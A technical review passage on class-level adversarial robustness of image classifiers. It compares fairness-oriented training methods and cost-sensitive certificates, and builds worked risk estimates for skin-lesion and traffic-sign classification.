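| Method and test | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class | Change in the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL, original test, PGD | 43.6% → 47.3% | 17.3% → 30.5% | +2.6 points |
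| FRL, 2025 retest, AutoAttack | 47.0% → 46.1% | 18.8% → 26.4% | −1.9 |
| BAT, original test, PGD | 47.1% → 55.5% | 18.8% → 29.7% | +8.1 |
| BAT, 2025 retest, AutoAttack | 47.0% → 44.9% | 18.8% → 21.9% | −2.7 |
| CODAT, AutoAttack | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% | −2.0 |
| Spectral, added to TRADES, AutoAttack | 52.5% → 53.5% | 23.2% → 36.3% | −0.4 |
| Spectral, added to TRADES-AWP, AutoAttack | 56.2% → 54.7% | 25.8% → 37.0% | −2.9 |

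Zhi and colleagues' retests do not support the original tests of FRL and BAT, which seemed to show that a developer could improve both the weakest class and the average. BAT's gain in the weakest class shrank from 10.9 points to 3.1, and its average fell below that of ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, BAT lowered both the average and the weakest class by about half. The retests used a stronger attack, but this explains only part of the difference, since BAT's average was also below that of ordinary adversarial training when Zhi and colleagues used PGD.

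The apparent loss in average accuracy also depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CODAT gains 13.5 points in the weakest class and loses 0.4 points on average. Compared with TRADES, which gave the highest average in the same experiment, it gains 7.8 points in the weakest class and loses 3.0 on average. Spectral regularisation barely lowered average accuracy when added to TRADES, but lowered it by 1.5 points when added to TRADES-AWP, a stronger method that also perturbs the network's weights during training. FRL did far worse from the same TRADES-AWP baseline, cutting the average from 56.2% to 46.5% and raising the weakest class by only 1.9 points.

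Zhi and colleagues propose a single measure of this exchange, the fairness elasticity coefficient:

FEC = exp(relative gain in the weakest class − relative loss in the average)

Because the FEC compares two relative changes, it is highest when the weakest class starts very low. CODAT's FEC is 2.03 on CIFAR-10, where it gains 13.5 points and loses 0.4, but 3.24 on STL-10, where it gains 7.5 points and loses 4.3. Reporting both changes in percentage points avoids making the improvement with the larger loss look better.

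CODAT's formula also shows how a penalty for inequality can lead to levelling down. Compared with equal weighting, it multiplies a class's weight by 1 + z√η, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the class's loss exceeds the average. With η at 0.3, the value chosen for the small network, a class one standard deviation above the average gets 1.55 times the usual weight. With η at 2, any class more than 0.7 standard deviations below the average gets a negative weight, so the training objective improves when the network does worse on that class.

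When Zhi and colleagues raised η from 0.1 to 2, average robust accuracy fell steadily, while the weakest class improved and then got worse. They attribute the decline to excessive caution. Negative weights may be part of the explanation, since making strong classes less robust does not help the weak ones.

Other methods change the labels instead of the weights. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network with labels that were more certain for hard classes and less certain for easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two weakest CIFAR-10 classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average changed only from 52.1% to 52.4%.

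Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, used labels that also record how each training picture had been altered. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy under PGD attack from 29.7% to 67.3%, but the gap between classes barely narrowed, with the standard deviation of class errors under attack falling from 15.8 to 15.3 points. They do not report accuracy for the weakest class. The paper's headline 5.73% reduction in class imbalance is a relative change, measured on unaltered pictures.

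Even the gain in the average needs testing with a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, which Amerehi and Healy did not use. Accuracy fell only from 73.3% on unaltered pictures to 67.3% under PGD with an attack limit of 0.03, nearly twice the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Such a small drop can mean that the training has obscured the gradients that PGD relies on.

*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets the training perturbation separately for each class when some classes have far fewer examples than others. *Generalist++* (2025) reports more even class results on CIFAR-10 from a method designed to improve overall performance, so narrowing the gap between classes may not always require lowering some classes' scores to raise others'. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that adjusting class weights often lowers overall accuracy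 or robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the better methods raise the weakest class by 11 to 14 points and lower the other nine by an average of 0.4 to 3 points. That is a reasonable trade for a higher minimum, but none of these methods comes close to making the classes equal. On CIFAR-100, neither CODAT nor spectral regularisation got the weakest class above 4% under AutoAttack. With current methods, the developer of an application with that many similar classes cannot count on a useful minimum for all of them and has to decide which ones need protection most.

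## Weighting errors by the harm they cause

Robust recall counts every mistake about a melanoma equally. But if the classifier labels a melanoma as another skin cancer, the patient will still see a surgeon, whereas if it labels the melanoma as a mole, the patient may go home untreated. A cost matrix records how much harm each mistake does. Like a confusion matrix, it has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The values below are invented.

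| True class | Answer "melanoma" | Answer "basal cell carcinoma" | Answer "mole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mole | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cost-sensitive robustness covers only mistakes with a cost above zero. For a true class y, let Ω_y be the set of these wrong answers. An input of class y passes at ε if no perturbation of size ε or less can make the classifier give an answer in Ω_y. If every wrong answer has a cost, this is the ordinary robustness check. If "mole" is the only wrong answer with a cost for melanomas, a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer from melanoma to basal cell carcinoma does not count as a failure.

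### Proofs against selected mistakes

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced cost matrices to provably robust neural networks. For an image x of class j and a harmful answer k, they calculate J(x, k), a lower bound on the lead of j's score over k's under any perturbation within an l∞ limit. The exact minimum lead is too hard to compute, so they use an existing technique that replaces each unit's on-or-off rule with a convex region containing it. This turns the search into a linear program. The image is certified if J is at least zero for every harmful answer.

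When costs differ, they summarise a test with the robust cost:

robust cost = Σ_x Σ_{k in Ω_y} C_yk × [1 if J(x, k) < 0, otherwise 0] ÷ (number of images whose class has a harmful answer)

C_yk is the weight given to the harm of mistaking class y for class k. Training adds the penalty log(1 + Σ C_yk · e^(−J(x, k))) to the usual loss. The penalty grows as the classifier comes closer to making a harmful mistake, and mistakes with C_yk = 0 add nothing to it.

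The table compares networks trained against all mistakes with networks trained only against the listed ones. It gives the share of images without a proof.

| Dataset and l∞ limit | Mistakes that count | Trained against all mistakes | Trained against these mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4 read as 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 8 read as any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Any odd digit misread | 14.5% | 10.0% |
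| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Frog read as bird | 19.9% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dog read as any other class | 57.2% | 28.9% |

The gain is largest when only a few kinds of mistake matter. Protecting a single pair of digits removed about 90% of the failures, but protecting all five odd digits removed only 31%. Clean error stayed close to 3.4% on MNIST and fell slightly on CIFAR-10, probably because the network had fewer constraints to satisfy.

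The method did not scale, because its computation grows in the worst case with the square of the network's size. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans had to approximate the bounds with random projections, and they used a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Even then, the networks misclassified about a quarter to a third of unaltered pictures. Zhang and Evans described their models as toys and said that the approach needed considerable progress before realistic use.

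### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, gives proofs for much larger networks because it never looks inside them. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest l2 radius that the shares of these answers can guarantee. If the top class gets a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up gets p_B, no perturbation shorter than R changes the answer:

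R = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, a perturbation of length δ can lower the top class's value by at most δ/σ and raise any other class's value by at most δ/σ. R is the length at which the top class's value and another class's could become equal.

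The tester estimates the shares because nobody can compute them exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to find the top class and another 100,000 to measure its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. The smoothed classifier correctly classified 49% of ImageNet images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a user who wants it must also classify noisy copies of every new image.

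Two recent papers reduce these drawbacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) uses no noise. Its proofs rely on limits to how fast a network's scores can change, and it extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. It argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high when a guarantee must be absolute. But for a class score based on 1,000 images or fewer, that chance is small compared with ordinary sampling error.

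A more serious problem for class-level scores is that smoothing widens the gaps between classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels. As σ rose from 0.12 to 1.0, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while the highest class accuracy fell from 92% (automobile) to 68% (ship). They attribute this to the geometry of the regions that a network assigns to each class. If other classes surround a region, noise pushes many noisy copies of an image out of it, and the region shrinks as the noise grows.

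The usual summary, the mean radius of correctly classified images, can hide this because it leaves out the images that the network got wrong. Over the same range of σ, that mean rose from 0.34 to 1.07, since a certified radius grows in proportion to σ. With the misclassified images counted as zero, the mean rose only from 0.28 to 0.50. A report of a class's mean radius should therefore include the class's recall.

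### A radius for harmful mistakes only

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, combined smoothing with a cost matrix. For a correctly classified image of class y, where p_k is the share of noisy copies that receive the answer k, they compare three radii:

- standard radius = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(largest p_k among all wrong answers)]
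- group radius = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(largest p_k among the answers in Ω_y)]
- pair radius for answer j = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)]

A perturbation within the group radius cannot produce any harmful answer, and one within the pair radius for answer j cannot produce j. The group radius is at least as large as the standard radius, because the largest share among the harmful answers cannot exceed the largest share among all wrong answers. For the same reason, the pair radius for a harmful answer is at least as large as the group radius.

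Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of an image fall into classes as follows, with the remaining 4% spread over other harmless classes. The last column gives the worst-case value of each share under an l2 perturbation of size 0.5.

| Class | Share of noisy copies | Φ⁻¹ of the share | Share after a perturbation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 80% | 0.84 | at least 43.7% |
| Harmless runner-up | 15% | −1.04 | at most 48.5% |
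| Harmful class | 1% | −2.33 | at most 9.2% |

The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47, so the image fails a test at ε = 0.5, and an attacker might make the classifier return the runner-up. The group radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 2.33) = 0.79, so the image passes the cost-sensitive test. The harmful class cannot win at ε = 0.5 because its share stays far below that of the true class.

With real samples, the certification works in five steps:

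1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common answer as the top class.
2. Classify a large new batch and count every answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit for the top class's share at confidence 1 − α. Assume that all other copies went to a single rival, and compute the standard radius from that.
4. Calculate a lower limit for the top class at confidence 1 − α/2 and an upper limit for each harmful class at confidence 1 − α/(2|Ω_y|), where |Ω_y| is the number of harmful classes. Compute the group radius from the lower limit and the highest of the upper limits.
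5. Return the larger radius, or abstain if neither is above zero.

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the example gives about 0.41 in step 3 and 0.78 in step 4. Step 3 can give the larger estimate when the runner-up is harmful and has nearly all the remaining copies, because having to set limits on several classes lowers the estimate from step 4. In a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images, step 3 gave the larger estimate for 0.9% of cats when one wrong answer was harmful and for 22.1% when all nine were.

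Xin and colleagues prove that each estimate holds with confidence 1 − α. When a tester takes the larger of the two, an error in either can produce a false certificate, so the chance of one could reach 1.5α, or 0.15% here. A tester can remove this small flaw by using a slightly smaller α.

### What the training gains

Any smoothed classifier can get the larger radius without retraining. For one CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way on noisy images, changing only which mistakes counted as harmful raised the share of cat images with certificates at ε = 0.5 from 22.3% when every mistake counted to 33.6% when only bird, deer and dog counted, and to 50.4% when only dog counted.

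Xin and colleagues also designed a training method, Margin-CS, which adds a penalty for images whose radius is positive but below a chosen threshold. For sensitive classes, the threshold is higher and the cost matrix weights the penalty. The table gives certified cost-sensitive robustness on CIFAR-10, with σ and ε both at 0.5. The middle column shows the best result from older methods, which Xin and colleagues modified to give extra weight to images of the sensitive class.

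| Harmful mistakes | Best method for overall robustness | Best older method with extra weight | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat read as any other class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Bird or deer read as any other class | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Cat read as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat read as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

With Margin-CS, certified robustness for cats doubled from 27.3% to 54.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 65.9% to 67.5%. Most of the robustness gain came from giving cats extra weight, which alone reached 53.5%. With 1,000 test cats, the remaining difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Margin-CS has a clearer advantage when only some errors are harmful, because extra weight on cats cannot distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

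The error rate for cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, partly at the expense of dogs, as the share of unaltered dogs that the network labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. This could happen because the cost matrix penalized misreading cats but not wrongly answering "cat". A developer who also needs "cat" predictions to be precise has to add penalties to the matrix's column for that answer.

Raising the weight of the penalties increased certified robustness for "cat" from 51% to 81% but lowered overall accuracy from 67% to 58%. On the full ImageNet dataset, certified robustness for "street sign" was 84%, compared with 70% for the best method that did not weight errors, but overall accuracy was 53.4% instead of 57.1%. With ImageNet's usual 50 test images per class, the 14-point difference in robustness amounts to seven images.

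Xin and colleagues also compared Margin-CS with Zhang and Evans's method on cats misclassified as dogs, at an l2 limit of 0.25. The two had similar certified robustness, 93.5% and 92.4%, but Margin-CS was far more accurate overall, at 80.9% against 61.2%. Zhang and Evans's method could not run on the larger images in the study.

The paper's robust costs are less reliable than its certified shares. If only one kind of mistake counts and its cost is set to 1, the robust cost must equal the share of images without a certificate. For cats read as dogs, the network trained on noisy images has 49.6% without a certificate but a listed cost of 0.18, while another network has 19.6% without one and a listed cost of 0.31. No single cost for this mistake would produce both listed costs.

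The most practical test used HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. Xin and colleagues gave ten times as much weight to calling a malignant lesion benign as to the opposite mistake.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision for "malignant" | Recall for "malignant" | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER, best without costs | 82.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| SmoothAdv with extra weight | 81.8% | 39.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
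| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

Margin-CS is clearly better than the other methods, but it still misses 58.7% of malignant lesions without any attack. The accuracy column barely reflects these misses. About 16% of the lesions are malignant, so a program that always answered "benign" would be about 84% accurate. The certificates also cover only small changes, since an l2 perturbation of 0.5 can alter a thousand pixel values by no more than four steps each on a 255-step scale.

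### Certificates for one class or for groups of classes

A spammer wants the filter to pass spam and gains nothing when it blocks a genuine email. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-class network that certifies robustness for only one sensitive class, such as spam or malware.

Their network computes a score g and answers "malware" when g is above zero. It is built so that g is a convex function, which means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. The slope at a point therefore limits how fast g can drop in any direction, however far the input moves. If g is 3 for a file and the slope there is 2, g cannot reach zero within a distance of 1.5. In general:

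r(x) = g(φ(x)) ÷ (L × size of the gradient of g at φ(x))

Here φ is a simple preprocessing step, and L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Convexity sets no such limit on how fast g can rise, so harmless files get no certificate.

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10 cats and dogs it took 0.0018 seconds per image, compared with about 5.8 for randomized smoothing, and unlike smoothing it has no chance of producing a false certificate. For malware stored as images, where each pixel is one byte of the file, a certified radius of r in l1 distance (the sum of all the changes) means that an attacker cannot escape detection by changing r or fewer bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this guarantee has little immediate practical value, because an attacker can change many bytes at once by reordering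 unrelated instructions.

Convexity also restricts what the network can learn. Without the preprocessing step, it correctly classified only 73.4% of the cat and dog pictures it was trained on. The main method handles two classes, with only a small demonstration for more than two. A one-sided certificate also suits spam better than road signs, because attackers can create false signs as well as hide real ones, as Ma and colleagues showed.

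Certificates for one class are easy to inflate. If the developer lowers the threshold until the network labels every file as malware, the sensitive class has infinite certified radii, but no harmless file is classified correctly. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compared methods at the threshold where clean accuracy was equal in both classes.

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) have the developer specify harmless confusions rather than harmful ones, by grouping similar classes into affinity sets, such as highway and river in satellite pictures. The network then looks for a group of top-scoring classes that all belong to one set and remain the top-scoring classes under every perturbation within ε. If it finds none, it rejects the image. This resembles merging cat and dog into "pet", except that the network keeps its separate labels and the sets may overlap.

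On EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land, the share of images with a correct and certified answer rose from 74.9% to 81.9% when the affinity sets allowed confusion with highways, rivers and two kinds of cropland. The rejected share fell from 20.4% to 15.1%. On CIFAR-100, with its own 20 groups as affinity sets, the certified share rose from 28.1% to 32.3%. Part of each gain comes from easier scoring, because an answer counts as correct if the true class is anywhere in the certified group.

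An affinity set treats confusion between its classes as harmless in both directions, so it cannot represent that calling a melanoma a mole is worse than the reverse. However, a certificate based on affinity sets works for new images because it does not depend on their true class, which is unknown. Leino and Fredrikson argue that every certificate must meet this condition. Xin and colleagues' group radius depends on the true class, because that class determines which answers are harmful. A hospital can therefore use the group radius to measure how many malignant lesions in a test set are protected, but not to certify a new patient's diagnosis. The feature-convex certificate depends only on the network's answer, so it also works for new inputs.

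### Where the costs come from

None of the cost matrices in these experiments came from measured harm. Zhang and Evans had in mind a forger who alters the amount on a cheque, so they set the cost of misreading a digit to the square of the difference between the two digits. Reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64, and reading a 1 as a 2 costs 1. On CIFAR-10 they made confusing a vehicle with an animal ten times as costly as confusing two vehicles, and acknowledged that these datasets have no obvious real costs. Xin and colleagues' ratio of 10 to 1 for skin lesions reflects the judgement that a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, but they cite no clinical source for the number.

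The matrix also depends on whose costs it records. Zhang and Evans define costs as harm to whoever deploys the model, while Xin and colleagues set a cost to zero when an attacker has little reason to cause the mistake. The two approaches give nearly the same costs for a forged cheque, since the forger gains what the bank loses. But fog involves no attacker, so a matrix based on attackers' motives can leave out seriously harmful mistakes caused by weather.

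The robust cost can also overstate harm, because it adds up the costs of every wrong answer an attacker could reach. Under the invented matrix at the start of this section, a melanoma that could be turned into either other class counts for 12, though a single diagnosis can do at most 10 units of harm. The sum can also rank two images in the wrong order. An image with nine reachable mistakes costing 2 each counts for 18, which puts it above an image with one reachable mistake costing 10. Using the largest reachable cost instead of the sum avoids both problems.

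A cost matrix also gives hesitant and confident mistakes the same weight. *Fragility-aware Classification for Understanding Risk and Improving Generalization* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers that are both 75% accurate, but one gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.8. If a doctor reviews the uncertain cases, the more confident mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. The paper proposes a fragility index that penalises large, confident errors. A developer who keeps using a cost matrix could approximate this by adding "refer to a doctor" as another answer with a lower cost.

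### Changing the price of a missed tumour

Since the ratio of 10 to 1 is a judgement, a conclusion that depends on it needs testing at other ratios. This can be done for the skin lesion results. If a missed cancer costs c and a false alarm costs 1, the robust cost per image is:

c × 0.162 × (share of malignant lesions without a certificate) + 0.838 × (share of benign lesions without a certificate)

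The published results include the malignant share. The benign share, calculated from the published robust cost, is about 12% for Margin-CS and 15% for MACER, assuming that the test images have the same mix as the whole dataset. The table also includes two programs that each give the same answer for every image.

| Cost ratio | Margin-CS | MACER | Always "benign" | Always "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
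| 1 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 to 1 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 3.25 | 0.84 |

Margin-CS beats MACER at every ratio, so it is the better training method whether or not 10 to 1 is the right choice. But the ratio does affect whether Margin-CS is worth using, because it has the lowest cost of the four only between about 2 to 1 and 7 to 1. At the paper's ratio of 10 to 1, a program that calls every lesion malignant would have a lower cost. This result does not depend on the estimate for benign lesions, because the malignant lesions without a certificate alone add 1.07 to the cost of Margin-CS.

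If a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, answering "malignant" gives the lower expected harm whenever the probability of cancer is above 1 in 11, or 9%. In this dataset the probability is 16% before anyone has looked at the image. A classifier that applied the ten-to-one ratio would therefore answer "malignant" very often, but Margin-CS does so for only about 13% of lesions, according to its published precision and recall. Xin and colleagues chose its settings to keep overall accuracy close to that of the other methods. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so this requirement works against the cost matrix.

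Few dermatologists would want a program that sends every patient for a biopsy. If they prefer Margin-CS to it, they are implicitly treating a missed cancer as less harmful than about seven false alarms, or considering factors that the matrix leaves out, such as the limited number of surgeons. The best choice also depends on how common malignant lesions are. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are malignant, the same calculation at 10 to 1 shows that labeling every lesion benign does the least harm of the four options. Margin-CS becomes the best choice there only when a missed cancer counts as more harmful than about 18 false alarms.

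## Calculating an application's risk from class scores

The choice between skin lesion classifiers depended on how common malignant lesions were and how much harm a missed one did. A robustness test doesn't measure either, so a tester has to combine class scores with information about the application to estimate the risk of using a classifier in it.

### The terms of the risk sum

Let c be a true class, z a condition such as fog, and k a wrong answer. The expected harm per input is:

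risk = Σ_c Σ_z Σ_k P(c) × P(z given c) × P(k given c and z) × S(c, k, z)

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| P(c) | Exposure of the class, such as the share of road signs that are stop signs | Records of the application |
| P(z given c) | Exposure of the condition for that class, such as the share of stop signs that a car passes in fog | Weather and traffic records |
| P(k given c and z) | How often the classifier gives the wrong answer k for that class in that condition | Robustness test |
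| S(c, k, z) | Severity of that mistake in that condition | Accident data or expert judgement |

The robustness test measures how often the classifier gives each wrong answer for each class under each condition. This rate is a cell of a confusion matrix divided by its row total. The severity of an error may depend on the condition as well as on the true and predicted classes. For example, a needless stop is more dangerous in fog because the driver behind has less time to react.

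Siedel and colleagues also define risk as probability combined with severity, and they say that their corruption test addresses only the probability of failure. Nearly all class-level scores also leave out severity.

### Two sign classifiers in fog

The following invented example compares two classifiers, A and B, on signs in fog. For simplicity, it assumes that all wrong answers for a given sign are equally severe. Each harm figure is the sign's share multiplied by its severity and the classifier's error rate.

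| Sign | Share of signs | Severity | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Expected harm, A | Expected harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5% | 100 | 10% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Speed limit | 45% | 10 | 4% | 5% | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| Information | 50% | 1 | 2% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| All signs | 100% | | 3.3% | 4.85% | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Classifier A makes fewer errors but causes about twice as much expected harm. Stop signs account for 15% of its errors and 72% of that harm.

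As with the severity of a missed cancer, the conclusion needs testing at other values. If the other two severities stay fixed, B does less harm whenever a missed stop sign counts for more than 15 units. People who disagree about whether it should count for 50 or 200 can therefore still agree on B.

The conclusion is more sensitive to where the fog occurs. If fog gathers mainly on motorways, where stop signs are rare, the signs in fog might be 1% stop signs, 49% speed limits and 50% information signs. Expected harm is then nearly equal, at 0.31 for A and 0.29 for B. The formula therefore uses the probability of fog for each class rather than one figure for all signs.

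A full estimate also includes clear weather. Suppose A misreads 0.1% of every kind of sign in clear weather and B misreads 0.3%, so their expected harms are 0.01 and 0.03. B's advantage in fog outweighs its disadvantage in clear weather only if cars pass more than about 5.6% of signs in fog. A carmaker might therefore do best to use A in a desert and B on a foggy coast.

### An average for weather, a maximum for attackers

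Fog affects signs in proportion to how often they appear in it, so an average weighted by exposure is the right summary. Attackers can choose the sign. Suppose the error rates in the table also held for signs that an attacker had altered. One attack on a stop sign would do 0.10 × 100 = 10 units of expected harm against A and 2 against B. Attacks on speed limits would do only 0.4 and 0.5 units, and attacks on information signs even less. An attacker who wants to do the most harm picks the stop sign, and its 5% share of all signs no longer matters. The summary for this attacker is a maximum:

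harm per attack = max over c and k of P(attack turns c into k) × S(c, k)

A common definition of adversarial risk lies between the two. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the most damaging perturbation for each input, then averaging the damage over all inputs. This corresponds to an attacker who can choose the perturbation but not the sign. In the example, that attacker's expected harm against A is 0.69 per sign, compared with 10 for an attacker who can also choose the sign.

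To include attacks in the same sum as fog, the tester needs to know what share of signs attackers alter, which is usually unknown. Schwerdtner and colleagues use a 0.1% chance of an attack on a street sign as an illustration, not an estimate. A tester can instead calculate the attack rate at which the decision would change. If all other signs are seen in clear weather, A does less harm as long as attackers alter fewer than about one sign in 400. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected harm is 0.020 for A and 0.032 for B, even though each attack does five times as much harm with A as with B.

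Unlike a fog rate, an attack rate can also change with the classifier. If a developer makes stop signs harder to attack, attackers may switch to speed limit signs. Siedel and colleagues leave adversarial robustness out of their work on machinery safety because they regard it as mainly a security concern. For an application that faces both fog and attackers, it makes sense to report the expected harm from weather separately from the harm per attack, along with the attack rate at which the choice would change.

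An attack's success rate gives a lower limit on the harm per attack, and the share of inputs not proven robust gives an upper limit. Cost-sensitive certificates can lower this upper limit because they need to rule out only harmful mistakes.

### Key risk indicators

Schwerdtner and colleagues, who worked at the testing company Neurocat and at Volkswagen, took their definition of risk from statistical decision theory. For a classifier f, they write it as a double integral:

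ρ = ∫_X ∫_N L(f(x + δ)) dP_x(δ) dP(x)

The loss L is the damage from the decision that follows the classifier's answer. The inner integral averages L over the perturbations δ that may affect an image x, weighting each by its likelihood. The outer integral averages the result over the images that the application produces. In practice, the tester draws images and perturbations at random and averages their losses.

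They call this mean a key risk indicator when it covers a single situation, such as city streets in rain. The total risk is a weighted sum of the indicators:

ρ ≈ Σ_i α_i × ρ_i, where the weights α_i add up to 1

If each situation contains one class under one condition, α_i is its exposure and ρ_i is its average severity-weighted error, so the sum is the same as in the sign example. Keeping the indicators separate also shows where the risk comes from. A high indicator for pedestrians in rain might lead a developer to check whether the training set has enough such pictures.

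The tester stores the loss for every image and perturbation in a table. When the application changes, the tester only has to choose new weights, not rerun the classifier. It would be sensible to store the classifier's answers too, because the tester can't apply different severities later with the losses alone.

The case study compared 20 residual networks with 72 or 114 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with different defences and kinds of data augmentation. Schwerdtner and colleagues tested them on four groups of perturbations:

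- sensor effects, namely changes in brightness and contrast, shadows and rotation
- random noise of three kinds
- rain and fog
- adversarial examples from three attacks

Training on noisy or otherwise altered pictures improved robustness to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts. Training with a different loss, guided complement entropy, greatly improved robustness to attacks but barely changed the other indicators. A single score would not have shown this difference.

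However, the study did not measure risk as it had defined it. The loss recorded only whether the predicted class changed and did not weight changes by severity, so a change from truck to car counted as much as a change from truck to frog. A change of class is also not always an error, because the classifier may already have been wrong about the unaltered picture, as Siedel and colleagues point out.

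The final score was also a plain mean of the indicators, with no estimate of how often each perturbation occurs. Suppose a network fails on 90% of adversarial examples and on 5% of pictures in each of the other three groups. Its score is 26% with equal weights, but 5.1% if attacks make up 0.1% of cases, as in the street sign illustration. Schwerdtner and colleagues say that the weights could reflect real frequencies and that meaningful loss functions and data distributions still need to be created. The study is best read as a demonstration of how to organise the calculation.

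Their pedestrian example shows why severity can need more detail than a cost matrix provides. Missing a pedestrian who stands where the car cannot drive matters less than missing one on ground the system has labelled drivable, even though the true class and the wrong answer may be the same in both cases.

### Severity levels for pairs of signs

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, did assign severities. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity. They gave every pair of true sign and wrong answer one of three levels:

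| Level | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety risk | "Pedestrian crossing" read as "school crossing" | 0 |
| 1 | Minor effects, accident unlikely | "Speed limit 60" read as "go right" | 1 |
| 2 | Possible serious accident | "Speed limit 30" read as "speed limit 80" | 10 |

A classifier's risk score is the sum of these scores over all its errors, divided by the number of test images. The tests covered three networks and a system in which all three vote, using half of the GTSRB test set and half of the ArTS test set, another collection of traffic signs. The voting system adds up the networks' confidences in each class, giving more weight to networks with lower risk scores. The table shows results under PGD attacks with a perturbation size of 0.03. Its risk scores are calculated from the published safety scores, which equal 1 ÷ (1 + risk score).

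| Classifier | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB level-2 errors | GTSRB risk score | ArTS accuracy | ArTS level-2 errors | ArTS risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.9% | 539 | 1.18 | 82.1% | 69 | 0.21 |
| VGG16 | 56.8% | 195 | 0.55 | 90.2% | 26 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.5% | 118 | 0.42 | 92.1% | 40 | 0.11 |
| Weighted vote | 62.2% | 48 | 0.28 | 93.1% | 15 | 0.06 |

On GTSRB, VGG16 was slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0 but made 65% more level-2 errors. On ArTS, EfficientNetB0 was the more accurate of the two but had the higher risk. The weight of 10 for a level-2 error matters little here, because the two networks rank the same by risk on both datasets as long as a level-2 error counts for more than about 1.3 level-1 errors. On unaltered GTSRB signs, EfficientNetB0 had both the highest accuracy and the lowest risk.

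Some of the severity levels are hard to defend. The published matrix assigns level 0 to misreading a stop sign as "go right", although a car acting on that error might enter a junction without stopping. With only three levels, one such choice can remove a dangerous mistake from the score.

The exposures come from the test set. For GTSRB this is a tolerable approximation, because its class sizes roughly match how often the signs appear on German roads. But the scores in the table apply to a road where attackers have altered every sign. EfficientNetB0 has a risk score of 0.029 on unaltered signs and 0.424 on attacked ones. If attackers altered one sign in a thousand, the model's overall score would be about 0.030. Attacks would do as much harm as ordinary errors only if they affected about 6.5% of signs.

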